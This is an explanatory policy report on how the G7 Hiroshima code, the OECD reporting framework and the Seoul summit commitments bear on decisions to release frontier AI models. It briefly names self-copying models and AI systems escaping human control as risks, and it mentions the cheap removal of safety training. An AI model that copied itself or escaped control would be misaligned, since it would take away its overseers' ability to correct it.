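# International forums on frontier AI safety and their influence on national model release decisions

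## What a model release is, who decides on it, and which forums exist

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The few companies that build such models make the initial decision about when anyone else may use them. Since 2023, governments have met repeatedly to discuss what these models can do and who should check them. They have met in the G7 group of large advanced economies, at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, at the United Nations, and in Paris in November 2026, where heads of government and company chiefs signed the same text. The meetings have produced declarations, codes of conduct, company promises and scientific reports, but it is much less clear whether they have changed the release of any model.

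### The stages of release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, which companies usually do in steps.

At first, only the company's own staff use the model. Then a few chosen partners get access, such as a large customer, a security firm or a government testing body. Paying users come next, through either an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Up to this point, the weights stay on machines the company controls. The last step is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Many models never reach this step, and some developers skip directly to it.

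The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment in a series that the nations at Bletchley commissioned (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), gives a finer scale of access with examples. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all. They could use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own interface, and Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, that is, train it further for their own purposes. The most open models have weights, training data and code that are all free to download and use. Few models are this open, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate label than "open source".

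For a government, the important difference is whether anyone can undo the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for misuse or shut the system down. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models have "no undo button". Licences are a poor substitute for this control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Safety training can also be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

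A government that wants to influence an open-weight release has to act before the weights are published. With a closed model, it can also act after release, but delaying the model gains only limited time because open-weight models catch up. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that they lag the best closed models by six months to a year.

### Who decides

The company that develops a model makes the first decision about whether to release it. In the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, it needs no permit. The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Companies' practices vary widely. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a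 developer should publish weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Governments can intervene with several kinds of power, and these do different things to a release.

Market regulation imposes duties on anyone who offers a product in a territory, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act is the main example for general-purpose models. A regulator can fine a company that ignores these duties or, in serious cases, take the product off the market. Companies can respond to these duties by releasing late in that territory or not at all.

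Export control limits who may receive a model. A government forbids companies to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or persons without a licence. Only governments with jurisdiction over the exporter can use this power, so most countries depend on other governments' decisions. A home government's action can affect access worldwide. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, and the company shut them down worldwide (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*).

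Governments can influence AI companies through procurement because they are large customers. A US national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The memorandum does not prohibit any model release, but a company that depends on public contracts will consider it when writing its terms of use.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The June order added a separate voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues found no stated purpose for those 30 days beyond deciding whether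 the order covers the model, and they could not tell whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing. Companies can legally decline to take part, though they may wonder how the government would then use its other powers.

A national release decision is a decision by a government or the EU to permit, delay, restrict, attach conditions to or reverse a release. The forums have no such power over companies, so their texts matter only if they influence a government or company that can make the decision.

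### What kind of text a forum produces

A treaty binds the states that join it. A state that breaches the treaty is responsible to the others under international law, and they can take it to a court or tribunal if the treaty provides for one. Companies normally have no duties under a treaty until a national law imposes them. The frontier AI forums have not used treaties. The closest example from the summer of 2026 is the agreement that 29 countries signed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw no clear commitments on offer.

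A political declaration is not legally binding, though a signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment. Its wording can still sound like a legal duty. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These are the standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with. The text also contains no penalty or complaints procedure. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

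The form is also loose in other ways. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and invited more to join. The Dutch version of the next day lists nine of each and adds "verification" to the sentence on urgent priorities. States cannot amend a treaty this easily. Governments sometimes also use declarations to preserve their freedom to act. In September 2026, the G20's innovation ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" in a statement that the US Department of Commerce published.

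A code of conduct is addressed to companies, which choose whether to follow it. One example is the Hiroshima code, which the G7 published in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI systems. A company that breaks it faces criticism, but the code itself imposes no penalty. A voluntary code can also be tied to a law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, and a company that doesn't follow it must still comply with the Act some other way.

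A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards body, of how to do or measure something, such as how to run a test and report the result. It has legal force only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it, and any penalty comes from that source rather than the standard itself. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have approved the first standard from their joint AI committee, as part of a programme meant to support the AI Act.

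### The forums from 2023 to December 2026

| Forum | Date | Participants | Main output | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | From 2023 | G7 governments; companies that choose to report | Hiroshima code; reporting framework run by the OECD | No |
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China; the EU; companies | Declaration; mandate for the safety report | No |
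| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Governments and companies | Seoul commitments by companies | No |
| Testing network | Since 2024 | Government testing institutes | Shared work on evaluation methods | No |
| Paris AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 100 countries; companies; civil society | Declaration, without the US and UK | No |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit | 16–20 February 2026 | Heads of government; companies | Summit declaration | No |
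| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders; AI company chiefs | Leaders' texts, partly on common assessment methods | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | First report and session, July 2026 | 40 experts; 193 member states | Scientific report; debate | No |
| Paris meeting | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies in the Dutch list | Paris Declaration | No |

As the last column shows, none of these outputs is binding in itself. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, governments and companies at Bletchley and Seoul agreed broadly to address the risks but avoided binding rules. Later forums have done the same. Any legal effect these outputs have today comes from national or European law.

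The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, France and India among the signatories of the February 2025 Paris Declaration. The US government, which suspended two frontier models in June, did not sign and so has not made even a political promise under the declaration. The United States is also missing from the Dutch list of participants for November 2026, as are China, Google and Meta.

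More meetings are planned for 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue holds its second session in New York in May, and its present mandate covers no session after that. The summit series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, dates a Swiss minister announced in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Britain takes over the G20 presidency that year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact does not yet have an agreed text.

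### Telling influence from coincidence

A forum's output has legal effect if it creates a duty that a court or regulator can enforce, directly or through national law. It has practical effect if it is not enforceable but changes the timing, scope or testing of a release, or the information behind it. It has no traceable effect if no document, official statement or change of conduct links it to the decision. This last grade describes only the evidence, so an output in it may still have influenced a decision, for example if a minister changed her mind at a summit and never told anyone.

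In a hypothetical case, a summit in March ends with a declaration in which governments ask developers to give a state institute thirty days to test any model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A company called Helix plans to release such a model in the country of Arvonia on 1 June. On 20 May, the Arvonian ministry asks Helix to wait thirty days so that its institute can test the model, and Helix waits. A newspaper reports that the summit delayed the release, but these events alone don't show whether it did.

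The dates allow it, since March comes before May, but this proves little because they also allow everything else that happened before May. An earlier record of the idea would rule the summit out. If a ministry memo from February already proposes the thirty days, the summit cannot have been the source, and Arvonia's diplomats may have taken the idea there themselves. Similarly, the US order to Anthropic in 2026 came three days before the Évian summit opened, so nothing the leaders agreed there can explain it. Bitter describes influence in the other direction, with the suspension pushing the other members' dependence on the United States to the front of the G7's discussions.

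If officials cite the declaration in the ministry's letter to Helix, the letter links the declaration to the ministry's action. If they cite only Arvonia's cybersecurity act, that link is missing, although they may have borrowed the thirty days from the declaration without saying so. Officials can also cite a text that didn't influence them. The Paris Declaration names the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Évian meeting in its second paragraph, which is evidence that diplomats read each other's texts but not that those texts affected any release.

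The hardest question is whether Arvonia would have done the same without the declaration, and it can only be answered by comparison with other cases. Whatever the letter cites, habit is enough to explain the delay if the ministry held back a different model for thirty days the year before. The explanation could also be a serious attack on a power grid, if a neighbouring country that stayed away from the summit asked Helix for the same delay just after the attack, in the same week as Arvonia. But suppose Arvonia had never delayed a model, and its officials were planning on ten days, then moved to thirty after March and gave the declaration as their reason. In that case the declaration only lengthened the delay, from ten days to thirty, because Helix would have waited ten days anyway.

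If Arvonia's parliament later writes the thirty days into a statute, and a regulator can fine a company that releases early, the declaration may have gained legal effect through that statute. The same questions still apply to the parliament, because legislators also copy a neighbour's law or what companies already do, so a statute can resemble a declaration without coming from it.

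## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the reports companies file under it

Generative AI was spreading fast when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and directed their ministers to develop an international framework for the most advanced systems. The leaders agreed two texts on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. The first lists 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the second, the Hiroshima code, sets out 11 actions that describe in more detail what those organisations should do. In December, the G7's digital ministers put both into a package with a further set of principles for everyone who works with AI, including firms that only use it.

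### What the code leaves to the company

Four of the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* bear directly on release.

| Action | What a company should do | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before and during deployment | Test the system at several points, with its own staff and independent outsiders, and reduce the risks they find | Which tests to run, which outsiders to invite, what result is bad enough to matter |
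| 2. Monitor after deployment | Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and act on them | How serious a problem must be, and what to do about it |
| 3. Report publicly | Publish a report on each significant new release, covering test results, capabilities and limits | Which releases are significant, and how much detail to give |
| 4. Share information | Tell other developers, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities and security risks | What to share, with whom and when |

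Action 1, the most detailed, lists dangers that developers should consider when they design tests, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. The tests are meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 doesn't define "unreasonable", so each company has to decide for itself which risks are unreasonable.

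Under action 3, a company should publish the results of its red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. These results should bear on the model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", but the G7 doesn't specify who should decide whether the model is fit or what standard they should use. Under action 4, developers should share what they know with public authorities "as appropriate". There is no deadline, so a company could arguably tell its government about a dangerous capability the day after release and still comply with the wording.

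None of the 11 actions includes an instruction not to release a model. Action 6, on security, mentions "unsanctioned release", but this refers to theft and leaks of model weights. The closest wording is in the preamble, under which organisations "should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that undermine democratic values", help terrorists, promote criminal misuse or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is worded as a prohibition, but it sets no threshold for "substantial" and assigns no outside body to apply it. It also concerns how a company deploys a system, so a company can often meet it by adding a safeguard and going ahead with the release.

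Suppose Helix, the imaginary company from the previous section, finds in testing that its new model can break into well-defended networks. It trains the model to refuse requests to do so, following action 1, and publishes the test results, following action 3. It can then release the model the next morning, having judged for itself that the remaining risk is reasonable. Arvonia's ministry might first learn of the danger from the published report.

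The G7 asks companies to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and it accepts that jurisdictions may implement the actions in different ways. A government could therefore turn any of them into law, but the code doesn't require it to.

### From code to questionnaire

At first, outsiders had no organised way to see whether companies were following the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento under Italy's presidency committed to monitoring its voluntary use. They assigned this to the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from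 10 countries between July and September 2024. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

AI companies helped write the questions that they would later answer under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a few organisations that don't sell AI, such as SaferAI, a French non-profit.

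A company fills in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* online. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation to the use of AI for the public good. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the company's name and invites the company to update the report every year.

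The OECD says on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, which lists the reports, that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. The process has a brand that gives participants some recognition, but the OECD warns that this neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. A customer who sees the brand on a company's website can conclude little more than that the company answered the questions.

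Few questions in the first version concerned the decision to release a model. The OECD asked how companies test whether a system is fit to leave development, how test results affect what they do next, and what they publish. A company could answer these questions without saying who approves a release or what would stop one.

That changed with version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026 alongside a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris. In question 2A of the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the OECD asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place first. From an honest answer, a government could learn whom to contact before a release and what evidence that person should have seen. In question 1A, the OECD asks how a company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable",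 a word the G7 left undefined in 2023. It lists the Seoul commitments, the safety promises companies made at a summit in May 2024, as one source of such thresholds. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. The OECD also asks whether a national AI safety institute takes part in the company's testing, but not what the institute found.

Most of the other changes make the form easier to complete, especially for small firms. Companies now mark whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems, and can answer many questions by ticking boxes. The form also has new items on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In its press release, the OECD presents the revision as a way to reach "beyond large model developers". The new form has better questions for frontier developers, but the OECD designed it largely with other companies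 in mind.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. A twentieth followed in May, and five more came between October and December. According to CAIDP, the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026.

The OECD has published two figures for how many of these reports it has analysed. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) gives the number as 20, while a later OECD page introducing the framework cites the same study but gives 25. The correct figure is 20, because the study came out on 25 September 2025 and the last five reports of that year arrived after it, starting on 15 October. The later page probably uses the total for the whole year.

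When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to a list published by the OECD (2026). By the end of November 2026, about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's site. The site had 35 reports for 2026 in all, 31 of which the OECD had published on 2 October. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first year had filed again.

These totals are a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part. Ten of the 2026 reports come from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, including one from RATP, the Paris public transport operator. A preparatory school in South Korea has filed in both years. The table covers ten well-known model developers.

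| Developer | Helped design the framework | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Google probably filed a report in 2026, but this is uncertain because the OECD's list has one American report in each year with no company name. The unnamed 2025 report must be Google's, since the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Google among the first 19 to file reports.

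Meta and Mistral AI helped design the questionnaire, but neither has filed a report. Mistral pledged in May 2026 to do so. DeepSeek may not be eligible, because participation is open only to organisations from countries that are in the OECD or have joined its AI recommendation or a related partnership, and China is in none of these groups.

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released major open-weight models, so the framework is of little use to governments for some of the releases that cannot be reversed.

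### OpenAI's report and its own safety policy

OpenAI filed its first report on 15 April 2025. The company already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which ties a model's release to how dangerous its capabilities are. Comparing the two shows how much the report adds.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) cites the company's Preparedness Framework and repeats its rules for releasing models without adding to them. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

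The answers on testing are longer and more concrete. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI also names the American and British AI safety institutes and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo as outside testers. For most details, it refers readers to its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its major models.

The report is more useful on who decides whether to deploy a model. OpenAI says a group of senior leaders from across the company reviews the safety tests and safeguards before a frontier model is deployed, and makes recommendations to management. A committee of the board oversees risk decisions, and a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches. OpenAI gives these details under a general question about how it governs risk, and the first questionnaire didn't ask for them in connection with release.

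But the account leaves out what happens if management disagrees with the reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a non-profit assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A careful reader of the 2025 report might infer this power from the word "recommendations". The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The report's answers on risk and governance don't mention this provision, though a government would surely want to know about it before relying on the thresholds.

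Anthropic filed on the same day and wrote much less. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the company's existing Transparency Hub. The answer on testing whether a model is fit to leave development is a single sentence that does this. The little new text covers staff training, the company's legal status and an agreement to share information about threats with other developers. The report's brevity isn't evidence that Anthropic's practices are worse than OpenAI's, because the linked material may be just as good.

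Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it considers necessary as its models become more capable, and lists the Hiroshima code as a related commitment. The policy did not originate from the code, because Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, the month before the G7 leaders agreed on the code. The company may have revised the policy later with the code in mind, but the listing doesn't show that.

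Timing also limits how useful these reports can be for release decisions. The OECD asks for updates once a year and lets companies describe their practices in general, but companies release models far more often. Anthropic's April 2025 report refers readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its current model at the time, and an official with a question about the next model would have had to look elsewhere. Action 3 of the code asks for a report on each significant release, but companies that meet this request do so through their own system cards.

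### Whether reporting changes anything

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's article on the main findings of the first round, describes the exercise as a sign that transparency is becoming the norm. It reports that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods. Several participants said that filling in the form had an unexpected benefit, because their technical, legal and executive teams had to talk to each other, which made it clearer who was responsible for what. Companies also used the published reports to compare themselves with their peers.

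Ema and colleagues heard much the same in interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Many valued the internal coordination. They differed on whom the reports were for, naming international bodies, regulators, business customers, the general public and their own staff. Some had to gather new information, while others mostly rearranged what was already public.

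This evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, and usually from the employees who wrote the reports. They are well placed to know whether the exercise helped their colleagues work together, but they also have some reason to think well of it. None of the OECD's ten findings links a report to a change in the timing or scope of a release. Better coordination inside a company could affect its next release decision, but an outsider would find that effect hard to trace.

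For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, many from researchers, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. They found the process valuable but the reports hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. A government would struggle to tell from these reports which of two developers tests more thoroughly before release.

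Critics object that a company can describe itself however it likes when nobody checks. Bogen and colleagues, who are broadly supportive, think that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risks well, and they recommend stronger verification. CAIDP welcomed the first reports, but in a June 2025 statement to the G7 it argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and asked the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. It also wanted an obligation, absent from the code, to shut down AI systems that escape human control.

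The Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to set measurable thresholds that someone outside the company can enforce, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. This system would be stronger than annual reports on general practices because it would warn the authorities about a particular model, possibly while there was still time to act.

Companies in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish those that were honest about their weaknesses and discourage others from joining. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected to it. The researchers concluded that the framework should give companies credit for being open, and that audits might work better under a separate scheme. Some interviewees also defended the framework's loose wording, pointing out that its broad definition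 of "advanced AI systems" had allowed it to cover AI agents and other new developments without a rewrite. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* also describes a discussion in which participants argued that voluntary schemes can complement national policy because they allow governments and companies to learn faster.

The worry about ranking is reasonable, because a company that admits to a gap in its testing gains little from the present system and could lose a lot from a league table. But that worry applies to scoring reports, not to checking whether their statements are true. An auditor could, without grading a company, confirm that its reviewers see every frontier model before launch. If such checks belong in a separate scheme, as Ema and colleagues suggest, the value of the reports depends on whether a regulator, a testing institute or a customer carries them out.

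So far, the clearest effect has been on the information companies publish. Through its report, OpenAI put an outline of its release procedure on an official international site, and under version 2.0, every participant is asked for a fuller one. The practical effect is small because much of the material was already public.

### What G7 governments have done since

The governments have put much of their effort into widening support for the process. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that back the process's aims, and by March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions. A parallel community of partners had 38 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Friends Group met in Tokyo that month and announced an action plan for 2026. Membership is voluntary and signals support for the principles, but it gives governments no new power over model releases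 and no right to see models early.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades G7 governments on selected summit commitments, from −1 for no compliance to +1 for full compliance. These scores are little evidence of whether the Hiroshima code is being followed, because the actions in the code are for companies. A government could score +1 for promoting the Hiroshima process even if every developer on its territory ignored the code.

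Bitter, writing for the same group in July 2026, reports that digital matters made up 47% of all commitments in the leaders' declarations at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and a smaller share at Évian in 2026. These percentages measure how much attention the leaders gave the subject. Bitter gives no compliance score for the commitments, and the analysis appeared only a month after Évian, too early for much of a record of compliance.

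The process has also lost some prominence among G7 leaders. At Kananaskis, they planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process" to build trust in AI. The leaders' texts from Évian don't mention it, even though the OECD had launched version 2.0 at a G7 event in Paris less than three weeks earlier. By Bitter's account, the leaders agreed at Évian to share data and to work towards "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models. An impartial evaluation needs someone other than the developer to examine the model, which the Hiroshima reporting framework has never required.

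## The safety promises companies made at the Seoul summit

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, each company promised not to release a model if it could not keep the risks below a limit set in advance. This promise goes further than the Hiroshima code, which the G7 had agreed less than seven months earlier and which does not oblige companies to hold back a model.

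### What the companies signed

Ten of the 16 original signatories are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. The later signatories are 01.AI and Minimax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

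The text has only eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Three of the duties matter most for decisions about releasing models.

The first commitment is to publish a safety framework, a document about severe risks in which the company explains how it will meet the other commitments. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025.

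Each company must also set risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It should explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them.

In Paragraph IV, companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

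The commitments also allow the signatories' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies announce the changes publicly and give reasons. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### From a test result to a release

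Suppose Helix, the imaginary company from earlier sections, signs the commitments and then builds a model that is good at hacking. It would have to go through five steps.

1. Helix tests the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Google DeepMind calls its own tests of this kind early warning evaluations. It sets an alert level below the real threshold, so that it has time to react before a model gets there.
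2. Helix compares the results with its threshold. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, gives an idea of what one looks like. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.
3. If the model is over the threshold, Helix adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for misuse and protect the weights against theft. It then estimates how much risk remains.
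4. Helix decides. If it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold, it can release the model. Otherwise it has to improve the safeguards, wait or give up on the model.
5. Helix publishes an account of how it has applied its framework. It may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would increase the risk, but it should share these with its home government "as appropriate".

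The company both sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. It should take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government, but again only as appropriate. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for most leading developers is the United States. Britain, which co-hosted the summit, has no special standing with those developers.

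According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Two years later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting their own thresholds. The commitments companies made at Seoul don't prevent them from setting a threshold so high that their next model is bound to pass.

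### Who published a framework

Three of the signatories published safety policies before the summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, perhaps with the summit in mind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) treats these three policies as the models for what the other signatories had promised to write.

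*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories by March 2025, a month after the deadline.

| Status in March 2025 | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
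| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document was a plan for managing severe risks. xAI did not replace its draft with a final version until August 2025.

According to METR, the six companies that had not published a safety framework by March 2025 still had not done so in December. One of them, the French company Mistral, missed a deadline that fell at the Paris summit. Several of the six, including Mistral and Zhipu, release open-weight models, which they cannot recall after release.

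The summit still deserves some credit for the nine frameworks that came from companies without an earlier policy. These companies had signed a commitment with a deadline, and most of them met it or came close. Some might have written a framework anyway, because customers and regulators were beginning to expect one, but it seems unlikely that so many would have finished by early 2025 without a deadline. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, published its second version on 4 February 2025, less than a week before the Paris summit.

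The companies' safety frameworks have had a practical effect on what information is available about releases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since also built on them.

### The promise not to release, two years on

Anthropic's original policy contained the clearest version of the promise. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It kept this commitment through several revisions, but by May 2025 Anthropic might lower its requirements under the policy if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was already adding to the danger.

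In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pause commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

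Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead and no competitor is about to catch up, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can do so.

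Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The promises would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but meets neither condition. For such a model, Anthropic commits to maintaining its current protections or better ones. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

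OpenAI had already taken a smaller step in the same direction in April 2025, when it added the clause about rivals' unprotected models to its Preparedness Framework. The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributed this to pressure on developers to release models quickly. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version better organised but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

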